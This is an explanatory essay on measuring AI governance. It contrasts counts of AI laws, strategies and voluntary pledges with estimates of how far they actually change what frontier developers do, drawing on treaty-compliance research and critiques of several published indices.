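# Counting AI governance commitments versus measuring how far they constrain developers

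## What is an AI governance indicator, and what counts as a constraint on a developer?

AI governance is the set of laws, policies, pledges and company procedures that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. A growing part of it concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Researchers and officials can't observe the quality of AI governance directly, so they rely on indicators, which are observable quantities that stand in for it. Examples include the number of AI laws a parliament has passed, a score for how strict those laws are, and the share of its promises that a company has kept.

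Such indicators can give opposite results, though people often treat them as interchangeable. A government may publish many documents that change nothing in any laboratory, and a company may keep every promise because it promised only what it was already doing. Understanding how this happens requires knowing what the documents are, what must happen between the publication of a text and a safer model, and which step in that process each indicator measures.

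### The instruments

A national strategy is a government's plan for AI. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025, for example, contains more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure, government adoption and international policy. A statement of principles sets out values without creating duties. The US government's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, for example, contains principles on safety, discrimination and privacy. Both examples appear in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union.

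A voluntary pledge is a public promise that no law requires. The two sets of pledges that matter most here are the 2023 White House commitments and the 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made on 21 July 2023. They include security testing before release and protection of model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also commits them, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds.

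The frontier safety framework that the Seoul signatories promised is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model shows them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the usual example. It first came out in September 2023 and has since reached version 3.4, as the index in METR's *Published company policies* shows. (METR is a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.)

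A code of practice spells out how to meet a duty that a law states in general terms. Companies can voluntarily use the EU's code for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter.

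Finally, a statute is a law that a legislature has passed. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with their own safety frameworks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025).

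Anyone who adds these up has to decide what counts as one unit, which is difficult because the instruments do different things. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that a statute can create a duty but leave its operation to later rules, while a strategy can provide funding without giving affected people any rights. Voluntary guidance may describe a practice in more detail than any law does, yet carry no penalty for companies that ignore it. Even basic labels can be inconsistent. AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, lists the White House commitments as "enacted" and the pledge that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced as proposed and not yet enacted, although both are voluntary promises by companies and neither went through a legislature.

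### From a text to fewer harms

Suppose a text requires outside experts to test a model before release. The text protects people only if three things happen in order. The developer has to do the testing (compliance), the testing has to differ from what the developer would have done anyway (changed practice), and the changed practice has to prevent some harm, for example because the testers find a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it before launch. Each step can fail even if the ones before it succeed. A developer might test for longer than it ever has and still release the model with the flaw.

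Most AI governance indicators measure only the first stage of governance, the written text. A volume count adds up documents, laws, pledges or signatures and gives each the same weight, so it requires only knowing that each one exists. Strength coding uses a written guide to score the content of each text, for instance on how demanding and enforceable it is. This gives much more information, but still only about the text. Prabhakar and colleagues' framework, which uses strength coding, does not estimate enforcement success or policy outcomes.

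Commitment trackers, which are public records that check or grade whether companies have done what they pledged, sit one link further along the chain. Outcome indicators, such as the number of incidents or how well a model's safeguards withstand attack, are at the far end. Changed practice lies between the two and is hard to measure, because it requires comparing what a developer did with what it would have done without the commitment.

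Researchers who study regulation outside AI divide up the problem in much the same way. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a framework for evaluating regulatory programmes that collects data separately on inputs such as budgets, on outputs, and on outcomes. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) describes such data as a precondition for asking whether a policy caused anything. But the data alone can't answer that question. If incidents fall in the year after a law takes effect, the law may be the reason, or the models may have changed, or people may have stopped reporting. Another essay in The Regulatory Review ranks the methods for telling these explanations apart, with randomised experiments first, then statistical studies of observational data, then matched case studies. A government can hardly choose at random which of a handful of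 frontier AI developers a statute covers, so the evidence will mostly come from the two lower-ranked methods.

### Constraint is a difference

Here, "constraint" means the difference between what a developer does under a rule or pledge and what it would have done otherwise. Compliance means doing what the rule or pledge requires. A developer can therefore comply fully with a pledge that does not constrain it, if it would have done the same thing anyway.

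The classic explanation of why this matters comes from the study of treaties. In the early 1990s a group of scholars observed that states mostly keep their international agreements with very little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement hardly matters and that disputes are best handled as management problems. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the observation but not the conclusion. States choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating agreements they expect to break. A high compliance rate may show only that most treaties require "modest departures" from what states would have done anyway.

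Their example is a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a rival district that kept its music budget, counts the wrong notes, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals make no difference, but the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier pieces. She can learn very little about the effect of the cuts from her count of mistakes until she controls for the difficulty of the music.

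Downs and colleagues use "depth of cooperation" to mean how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest two rough baselines for what states would have done: the state of affairs on the day of signing, or a continuation of the trend already under way. By this standard, some famous agreements look shallow. The SALT interim agreement froze US and Soviet land-based missile launchers at existing levels when the United States had none under construction, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying gases came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified.

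Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, adds a case that is almost too neat. For most of their history the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect. (Evidence emerged later that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data and may have gone well over its quotas, so even the compliance figures were shakier than they looked.)

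The arithmetic is easier to see in an example, which is invented. Take two pledges on testing by outside experts, each with one signatory, and let

constraint = (weeks of outside testing required − weeks done anyway) × share carried out.

| | Pledge A | Pledge B |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks required | 4 | 8 |
| Weeks the developer does anyway | 4 | 2 |
| Share carried out | 100% | 60% |
| Constraint, in weeks | (4 − 4) × 1.0 = 0 | (8 − 2) × 0.6 = 3.6 |

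The share for Pledge B applies to the six added weeks, so its developer does 5.6 weeks of testing instead of the 2 it would have done without the pledge. A volume count scores each pledge as one. A compliance tracker ranks Pledge A higher, and a journalist could fairly write that Pledge B's developer broke its word. Yet only Pledge B produced any extra testing. Raustiala makes the general point that low compliance does not by itself mean a rule is ineffective, and that high compliance may be a sign that a rule is ineffective.

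The formula is crude, and it breaks down when a developer already does more than the pledge requires. A company that tests for six weeks under a four-week pledge would score minus two, which makes sense only if the pledge led it to cut back. A pledge might have that effect. Putnam notes in *Resurrecting Compliance* that a state that exceeds a treaty's minimum can let its conduct worsen and still comply, and the same would hold for a company.

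The bigger weakness is that the same behaviour gives different results depending on the baseline. Suppose the developer under Pledge B had been adding a week of outside testing every year, and someone measures the result two years after signing. If the baseline is the practice on the day of signing, the constraint is 3.6 weeks. If the baseline is the trend, the developer would have reached four weeks without the pledge, and the constraint is only 1.6 weeks. In real cases, the baseline can be even harder to establish. The START treaty cut the nuclear warheads it covered by 40 percent, which looks deep against either baseline, but the Soviet political system on which a projection would be based had ceased to exist. Downs and colleagues could not decide how deep the treaty was.

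Environmental researchers have tried to turn the same idea into a standard score. *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, by Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, discusses a formula that starts with actual performance minus performance with no agreement. One version divides that difference by the largest possible improvement, which is the best collective result minus performance with no agreement, to give a score between 0 and 1. If twelve weeks of testing were the ideal in the invented example, Pledge B would score 3.6 ÷ 10, or 0.36. The political scientist Oran Young objected that nobody can say with much confidence what would have happened without a treaty, since technology and the economy are changing at the same time, and that people disagree about what the best result is. Hovi and colleagues concede much of this but reply, roughly, that every model in political science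 leaves things out, and in practice researchers have fallen back on structured expert judgement for the baseline. That approach seems right for AI too, because a rough estimate of the baseline with stated assumptions is more useful than a precise compliance rate that ignores the baseline.

One of the 2023 White House commitments resembles Pledge A. Companies promised to "red-team" their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) observed at the time that many AI companies already did this. A later finding that all seven signatories red-team their models would therefore be weak evidence that the pledge worked. The pledge could still have constrained some of them, since they may have tested less than others, or less thoroughly, before they signed.

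SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with a framework that the developer itself writes. The statute lists topics the framework must cover, and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Within those limits, the developer chooses its own commitments. How far the law constrains a developer will therefore depend heavily on those choices, which a count of statutes does not measure.

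Downs and colleagues also explain why pledges without enforcement should tend to be shallow when each party gains by cheating while the others keep their word. They model two states that each start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them, with any cheating punished by a return to high tariffs for a while. Deterring cheating on a 5 percent cut takes a punishment lasting two periods. As the cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. States that are unwilling to punish one another will therefore agree to small cuts and keep to them.

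Whether this carries over to AI companies depends on whether they face the same temptation. They do if developers that test slowly and carefully lose customers while their rivals hurry. If most developers want the testing for their own reasons, weak enforcement is much less of a concern, and the paper accepts that its argument is weak where such temptations are rare. The 2023 commitments did have the weak enforcement that the model associates with shallow promises. Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported that the text called for some third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

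### The case for counting

Researchers count documents partly because counting takes little work and can be repeated every year by the same method, as in the annual tallies in Stanford University's AI Index. Counts are also transparent, since a sceptic can go through the list and point out any entry that does not belong. Strength coding depends on readers' judgement, and an estimate of constraint depends on a counterfactual that two competent people may judge quite differently. Simple counts can also be informative in combination, without anyone having to score individual clauses. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that sixteen companies agreed at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, that four more joined later, and that twelve companies had published one by the time of METR's review.

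Another defence of counts is that they may register political attention before it leads to binding rules. Downs and colleagues allow that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement, though they doubt it can go much further without enforcement. The short history of AI policy offers some support for this defence. When the White House announced the 2023 pledge, it said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. Companies began to publish safety frameworks that September, and the Seoul signatories promised more of them in 2024. In 2025 the California Legislature made them compulsory for large developers, noting in its findings that the major companies already had them voluntarily. Someone counting frameworks in 2024 would have had an early sign of the 2025 law.

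Such sequences are easy to pick out in hindsight, though, and others run differently. The executive order was issued, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. In Europe, the binding AI Act entered into force in August 2024, eleven months before the voluntary code. A growing list of signatories to that code also doesn't mean that it binds more frontier developers. According to the European Commission, the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models, so a signature from any other company raises the count without making frontier development safer.

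## What do tallies of strategies, principles and laws measure?

Early counts of AI governance documents focused on ethics principles. In 2019 Jobin, Ienca and Vayena collected 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI from governments, companies and other organisations. They found that a few ideas, such as transparency, fairness and privacy, came up often, but the documents differed on what those ideas meant and how to put them into practice. Few countries then had a law written specifically for AI, so most of what researchers could count was principles. Researchers have since turned to counting national strategies and laws.

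### How the main counts are made

The best-known tallies appear in the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its latest policy chapter, *Policy and Governance* (2026), counts national strategies, national laws, US state laws and US federal regulations separately, using quite different methods.

For strategies, Stanford HAI updates data from Oxford Insights, a consultancy, to show which countries had published a national AI strategy by each year since 2019. For national laws, it works with Digital Policy Alert, a project that monitors digital regulation, and covers the G20 group of large economies. The appendix to the 2026 edition describes a mostly automated procedure for the laws. An AI agent searches a fixed list of legislative websites for terms such as "machine learning" and "algorithm" in the local language and collects pages that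 look like legislation. Google's Gemini model then classifies each text by whether it concerns AI and by document type, for example primary legislation, secondary regulation, strategy or executive order. A further pass records the sectors affected, the law's objectives and the agency in charge, and removes duplicates using titles and bill numbers. The model then extracts the passages that support its classification, and Stanford HAI staff check the included laws by hand.

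The method for US states is simpler. Staff search the websites of all 50 legislatures for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and count a law if its final version still contains the phrase. For federal regulations, they search for the same phrase in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, which publishes executive orders as well as agency rules.

The OECD's AI Policy Observatory mainly catalogues national AI policies and initiatives in a public database, rather than counting them, and other organisations build on it. According to *Data Critique*, a UCLA project page about Oxford Insights' 2024 index, the part of that index on national AI vision drew on the OECD observatory and a UN policy portal. Stanford HAI builds on Oxford Insights' data. If all three agree about how many countries have a strategy, that is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they may be repeating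 the same entries. The OECD (2026) has also begun to publish its own composite score, the OECD.AI Index, which has 28 indicators of how far countries have carried out its recommendation on AI.

Stanford HAI says the strategy data record what governments have published and should be read as "policy intent rather than actual progress". It gives a similar warning about the count of laws, because one major law can carry more weight and more enforcement than dozens of narrow ones. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which republishes that count, includes the same caution next to the chart.

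### Indices that mix documents with other things

Several country indices combine the existence of documents with measures of research, infrastructure, public opinion and much else. The documents' share of the score varies, but it can be calculated for the AGILE Index, published by a group of Chinese research institutes.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, score 40 countries on 43 indicators. They average the indicators into 17 dimensions, the dimensions into four pillars, and the pillars into a total, so each pillar supplies a quarter of the score. One of the pillars is called governance instruments and has seven dimensions. In six of them the researchers mostly check whether a country has a particular thing: a strategy, a governance body, national principles, a mechanism for assessing AI's impact, a system of standards and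 certification, and laws. Usually the country gets 100 points if it has the thing and 0 if it does not. (A general AI law that is still a draft, or has passed but is not yet in force, earns 50.) The share of the total that rests on such checks is therefore

6/7 × 25% ≈ 21%.

That includes bodies and mechanisms as well as documents, and a few checks on the strategy's content, such as whether it has an ethical component. A narrower version would count the dimensions on principles and laws in full, but only the existence of a strategy, which is one of four indicators in its dimension. The share would then be (1/4 + 1 + 1)/7 × 25%, or about 8 percent.

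Both figures are nominal weights, and the real influence on the ranking is probably larger. An item affects the ranking only if countries score differently on it, and scores on the instruments pillar range from 10.7 to 99.9, while scores on two of the other three pillars are much closer together. A single indicator, however, can have less influence than its nominal weight. All 40 countries have published a national AI strategy, so they all get 100 points for having one, and the indicator no longer distinguishes between them.

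The AGILE Index also has a pillar called governance effectiveness. Its indicators include public attitudes to AI, the proportion of women among AI researchers, the number of influential open models and datasets, and the number of research papers on AI governance. None of these records whether a developer obeyed a rule or whether the rule changed what the developer did.

Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index is broader still. Its 2025 edition (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) uses 69 indicators in six pillars to assess how far the governments of 195 countries can harness AI to benefit the public. Documents matter mainly in the pillars on policy capacity and governance. If the six pillars have equal weight, as the three pillars of the 2024 edition did, those two make up a third of the score, and documents account for part of that third. The index also deliberately favours neither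 law nor voluntary guidance, because Iida, Rahim and colleagues think different governments can reach similar goals by either route. This is defensible in a measure of readiness, but it means a high score is not evidence of binding rules.

A country can score much higher on policy than on government AI readiness overall. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reports that Egypt scored a perfect 100 for policy capacity, level with the United Kingdom, Serbia and Australia, but 57.5 overall, which placed it 51st.

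The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closest to testing whether documents and enforcement go together. Its publisher, the Global Center on AI Governance (2024), found in the first edition that 39 percent of the countries assessed had national AI strategies and that most of these lacked enforceability. The second edition, released in July 2026, compares 135 countries. Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people* reports that strategies, laws and international commitments are increasing, while enforcement capacity, oversight and transparency rules lag behind. African Wireless Communications (2026) likewise reports that many of the countries adopting strategies and laws lack the tools to enforce them. These findings suggest that a count of documents is a poor proxy for enforcement, because the documents are increasing faster than the capacity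 to act on them. The index covers human rights in areas such as policing, education and public services, so it is only indirect evidence about frontier developers.

Composite indices also disagree about which countries are ahead. China ranks first in the AGILE Index, eighth in Oxford Insights' index and second in a third index, which the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) announced in July. Some disagreement is natural because the indices measure different things, but a country's rank can also move because the compilers changed their method. China rose from 23rd to eighth in Oxford Insights' index in the same edition that replaced the index's central question and went from 40 indicators to 69. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of what China can do, and suspect that its true position is higher still. They may be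 right, but without scoring both years by one method, nobody can tell how much of the fifteen-place rise came from the change in method.

### One law, one point

A simple count of laws avoids having to choose weights by treating every law equally, but this causes other problems. By the G20 count, the United States passed 25 AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, South Korea passed 17, and France and Japan passed 10 each. China passed one, as did Argentina, Canada and India.

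This count would mislead anyone who read it as a ranking of how tightly countries control AI, because it would suggest that China barely controls it. The timeline of major policy events in the same chapter of the AI Index records that Chinese regulators issued final, mandatory rules on labelling AI-generated content on 14 March 2025. These rules seem to be missing from the count because regulators issued them, and the count covers bills passed by a legislature. Digital Policy Alert's software separates primary legislation from secondary regulation at an early stage, which is presumably where rules of this kind are excluded.

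In the AGILE Index, Zeng and colleagues count any legally binding document as a law, including decrees and executive orders, and they describe China as having legislated on generative AI since 2023. A large part of the difference between China's single law in one source and its first place in the other may therefore come from how each source defines a law.

The same decision affects the American figure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was one of the few federal measures aimed at frontier developers, because it included reporting requirements for advanced models. Congress did not pass it, so it would not be among the 25. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which Stanford HAI features as an example of recent legislation, is presumably counted. The act makes it a crime to share intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms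 to remove reported images within 48 hours. It has almost nothing to do with how developers train or test frontier models.

Another featured law, Japan's AI act, promotes research and use of AI, calls for a national plan and sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister. It counts for as much as any law that restricts companies. The European Union's AI Act doesn't appear under the EU's name because the chart lists only countries, even though the EU is a member of the G20.

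Giving every law equal weight also hides how a bill changes before it passes. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act began as a sweeping proposal, but legislators removed most of its obligations on private companies before passing it in 2025. A tally of enacted laws counts the weaker version as one law, just as it would have counted the original.

### Laws that restrict the regulator

A careful reader might roughly correct for some items in a tally mattering more than others, but it is harder to correct for laws that have the opposite effect from the one the reader assumes.

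In April 2025 Montana's governor signed a law that establishes a "right to compute". It protects the right of people and businesses to own and use computing resources, AI tools included, for lawful purposes. A government that wants to restrict that right has to show that the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. The main party that this law constrains is the government. (It does contain one duty for AI users: anyone who deploys AI to control critical infrastructure must have a risk management policy and a way for humans to override the system.)

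Stanford HAI counts eight AI-related laws passed in Montana from 2016 to 2025, and the right-to-compute law is almost certainly one of them. The legislature passed it, it deals expressly with AI, and the chapter discusses it alongside other state AI legislation. If it is included, it adds one to the national total, as California's SB 53 does.

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025) counted 59 AI-related federal regulations in 2024, and the 2026 edition counts 58 in 2025. The totals are nearly equal, even though federal policy reversed in 2025. In January the Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI and told agencies to suspend or rescind actions taken under it that conflicted with the new policy. In December another order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The 2026 edition lists both orders among the 2025 regulations, along with an export control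 rule on advanced chips and model weights that the administration rescinded in May. An order that dismantles earlier rules therefore adds to the total, and a rule withdrawn within months still counts.

A scored index can reflect a repeal better than a pure count can. Zeng and colleagues lowered the US score after the repeal of Biden's order, and they give this as the main reason the United States fell from first place to second in the AGILE Index. Lowering the score required them to judge that the repeal was a loss for governance, and pure counts are meant to avoid such judgements.

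### What counts as one law

The number of AI laws a legislature passes depends partly on how it divides provisions among bills. The US National Defense Authorization Act, the large annual bill that sets defence policy, can contain many separate provisions on AI, but, as Our World in Data's *National strategies on artificial intelligence* (2025) notes, it counts as a single law. California, by contrast, enacted separate bills in October 2025 on companion chatbots, on information about where AI-generated content comes from, and on intimate images made without consent. If its legislators had put the same text into one bill, California's tally would have been one instead of three, but companies would have had the same duties.

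Counting whole laws gives higher totals to legislatures that pass many short bills. Stanford HAI acknowledges that its totals may understate the amount of policymaking for this reason. The understatement distorts comparisons because drafting habits differ between countries and between states. Coding individual provisions, as researchers have now done for twenty jurisdictions, removes much of the problem.

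In the AGILE Index, Zeng and colleagues treat a regional law as a national one wherever it applies, so each EU member in the index gets full marks for a general AI law because of the same regulation, the EU's AI Act. This is fair for judging whether companies in a given country face such a law, but adding up the marks would wrongly suggest that Europe has passed more than a dozen general AI laws.

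Tallies can also count a law well before companies have to comply with it. Colorado's governor signed its AI act, one of the first state laws against algorithmic discrimination, in May 2024. The following year, legislators tried to narrow it but could not agree on amendments, so they postponed key compliance dates to mid-2026. The law counted from enactment, two years before companies had to meet its main duties. The AGILE Index adjusts for this crudely by giving half marks to laws not yet in force. South Korea's AI law received half marks because it had passed in December 2024 but was not due to take effect until January 2026.

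### Two counts of the same legislatures

A count is easy to repeat by the same method, but Stanford HAI and MultiState each count US state AI laws by their own rules, so comparing their totals shows how closely their counts agree. MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, published its figures in *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws enacted, Stanford HAI | 131 | 150 | 15% |
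| State AI laws enacted, MultiState | 99 | 144 | 45% |
| State AI bills introduced, MultiState | 634 | 1,208 | 91% |

Respectable sources report similar totals for state lawmaking on AI in 2025 but very different growth rates. A journalist could cite one to say that it grew modestly or another to say that it surged. Another measure, the number of bills introduced, almost doubled.

The 15 percent compares figures from two editions of the AI Index, and Stanford HAI may have revised the earlier figure between editions. The 131 comes from the 2025 edition, while the 2026 edition labels only the final year on its chart of state laws.

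The two counts are also not independent. According to a footnote in the 2026 chapter, the state tally includes only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". But according to the appendix, staff also included AI-related laws from MultiState's tracker, even when the phrase was absent. If they included all 144 laws on MultiState's 2025 list, at most six of their 150 came from the keyword search alone. That would explain why the 2025 totals are so close, but it would make the gap of 32 laws in 2024 harder to explain. Perhaps the earlier edition used the tracker differently, or one of the lists changed later. The closeness of the 2025 totals is therefore poor evidence that the method is reliable.

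The sources also rank the states differently. In Stanford HAI's totals for 2016 to 2025, California leads with 62 laws, followed by Maryland with 28, Virginia with 25 and Utah with 24. MultiState lists what it calls major actions on AI policy, which include regulations and executive orders as well as laws. California also leads this list, with 38, but the next four are Texas, Illinois, New York and Utah, with between 14 and 16 each. Maryland and Virginia are not in the top five. Some difference is expected because MultiState covers only major actions from "the past few years", but whether Maryland can claim second place in the country still depends on which list is used.

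Even a single organisation's counts can stop being comparable from one year to the next. For its 2025 edition, Stanford HAI searched national laws from 116 countries and territories for the phrase "artificial intelligence". For the 2026 edition, it used Digital Policy Alert's software and a longer list of search terms, covered only the G20 countries, and warned that the numbers may differ from those published a year earlier. The new method may well be better, but a change in the total between the two editions can't be read as a change in lawmaking.

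### What the counts are good for

The counts are good measures of political attention. In 2016 no G20 country had an AI-related law on record. US states passed fewer than 10 in 2020 and around 150 in 2025, and no plausible change in definitions would erase that increase. Stanford HAI counted 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Large changes like these are believable, but small ones, such as the difference between 15 and 45 percent growth, are not. The counts don't show whether more laws lead to better results, and the closest evidence on that comes from studies that count climate laws.

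Counts also show where governments are adopting AI policies. The number of national strategies has recently grown fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago, and more than half of the new strategies in 2024 came from emerging economies. A count of zero can also be informative if the reader knows what the search covered. Stanford HAI found no AI-related laws in Missouri or Rhode Island. A researcher looking for state AI statutes that might constrain a developer can therefore leave both states out, although companies there are still subject to general laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety.

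For the study of frontier developers, though, the most useful product of all this counting is the list itself. Someone has to find the laws before anyone can read them, and once they are in one place it doesn't take an elaborate scoring system to learn much more than the total reveals. MultiState sorted its 144 laws of 2025 by what they require and of whom:

| What the law does | Laws |
|---|---|
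| Contains no mandate, for example sets up a study group | 27 |
| Places duties only on the public sector | 22 |
| Addresses deepfakes | 67 |
| Places specific duties on private developers or deployers of AI | 28 |

Of the laws, 28, less than a fifth, put specific duties on the companies that make or deploy AI, and most of those are narrow, often covering one profession or one use. A stricter filter gives a similar result. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, tracked only bills that could affect private-sector development and deployment of AI. It found 210 in 42 states, of which 20 had passed.

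Two of MultiState's 144 laws (1.4 percent) are safety laws for frontier developers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The RAISE Act also requires these developers to write and share safety reports. If every other state AI bill of 2025 had failed, the count would have fallen from 144 to 2, but these frontier safety duties would have been the same.

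## How is the strength of an AI rule scored, and what do the scores show?

MultiState's sorting separates laws that put duties on AI companies from laws that don't, but it doesn't show how demanding those duties are or whether anyone can enforce them. That requires strength coding, in which two people who grade the same text by the same written guide should reach roughly the same score. The clearest account of what to grade comes from treaty research, where scholars compared binding agreements with vague declarations long before governments wrote rules for AI.

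### What a text can reveal

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes three properties that make an international agreement more or less like law. Obligation is how strongly the agreement legally binds its parties. Precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority it gives to third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret and apply the rules and to settle disputes.

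An agreement can have a lot of one property and little of another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority to apply it. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise, but its signatories made clear that it was not legally binding. The Sherman Act, a US antitrust statute, is binding but vague, and the courts have the authority to interpret it.

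Abbott and colleagues rank indicators of each property from high to low. For obligation, the ranking starts with unconditional duties, followed by duties with escape clauses, then exhortations to "endeavor" to do something, and finally an explicit statement that the text is not binding. The lowest level of precision is a rule so vague that nobody can determine whether an action complies with it. For dispute settlement, one form of delegation, the ranking runs from courts that issue binding decisions to purely political bargaining.

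These properties only partly match the three that strength coding is meant to capture. Precision is close to specificity, and obligation and delegation together cover much of enforceability, but stringency has no counterpart. Obligation does not measure stringency, since a nonbinding declaration can have exactly the same content as a treaty, and Abbott and colleagues deliberately exclude the strictness of a rule's content from their definition. They also exclude compliance, because including it would make it impossible to ask whether legal form improves compliance.

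| | Closest property in Abbott and colleagues | What the text shows | What the text can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stringency | None | What the rule requires | What its subjects already do |
| Specificity | Precision | Who must do what, when and by what test | How people will read the vague parts |
| Enforceability | Obligation and delegation | Legal status, the responsible body, its powers, the penalties | Staff, budget and willingness to act |

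A precise rule can constrain people less than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour below normal. The vague instruction would slow them to 40, but a precise speed limit of 55 would not slow them at all.

A score for specificity would treat the EU's and South Korea's thresholds for regulating AI models alike, because the two numbers are equally specific, although the EU's threshold catches more models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and puts extra duties on its developer, who can try to rebut the presumption. South Korea's threshold for its high-performance class is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and a model must also meet two other conditions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*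 (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained between the two figures is presumed to have systemic risk under EU law but falls outside the Korean class.

A coder can compare the texts of two rules to see which covers more models or requires more testing. To tell whether either rule requires anything new, the coder also needs to know what developers were doing before, which isn't in the rule.

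### Grading a national portfolio

Prabhakar and colleagues designed their rubric to grade everything a government has adopted on AI, because no single document represents a country's policy. An evaluator first sets a cutoff date and decides which kinds of instrument count, then lists every instrument with its date and legal status. Completing the list before scoring prevents anyone from adding a favourable document later to raise a weak score. For each sub-criterion, the evaluator then searches the whole portfolio for evidence, picks a score from 1 to 5, and cites the provisions that justify it.

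Each score has a written description, called an anchor. In general, a 1 means the search found nothing, a 2 means the portfolio mentions the issue without a specific commitment, and a 3 means it has a concrete but incomplete provision. A 4 requires clear provisions that explain how the commitment works, and a 5 requires detail on who is responsible, what the procedure is and, where relevant, how enforcement works. The evaluator must choose the highest anchor whose whole description fits. If documents are missing or nobody can translate them reliably, the item is "not scorable" and doesn't count toward the average, so a country doesn't get a 1 merely because its policies are hard to find.

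The criterion on enforceability has four sub-criteria: whether the requirements are technically feasible, whether anyone monitors compliance, whether there are penalties, and what legal force the policy has. The anchors for legal force are:

| Score | Legal status and force |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Purely informational, aspirational, or strategic", such as a national strategy |
| 2 | Voluntary guidelines with "no direct legal enforceability" |
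| 3 | "Soft regulatory tools", such as conditions on government purchases, or rules that bind only a narrow sector |
| 4 | A binding regulation or executive order with legal consequences for breaking it |
| 5 | Broad primary legislation with "strong, clearly defined enforcement powers and penalties" |

Prabhakar and colleagues give three illustrative scores for legal force. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get a 5, and Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, which is detailed but voluntary, would get a 2. The researchers have not scored any country's full portfolio, so the rubric has not yet produced a ranking.

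It is still possible to calculate how much legal force would matter in one. By default, the five categories have equal weight, as do the criteria within each category and the sub-criteria within each criterion. Enforceability is one of six criteria in its category, and legal force is one of its four parts, so the weight of legal force in the total is

1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/120, or about 0.8 percent.

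If a country replaced voluntary guidelines with a statute and rose from 2 to 5 on legal force, its overall score would increase by 3/120, or 0.025 points on a five-point scale. The statute would probably raise other scores too, for instance by adding penalties, but if all four parts of enforceability rose from 2 to 5, the overall score would still increase by only 0.1. The criterion on clarity and specificity has just one part, whether the policy has a good implementation plan, so the plan counts four times as much as whether the policy is legally binding.

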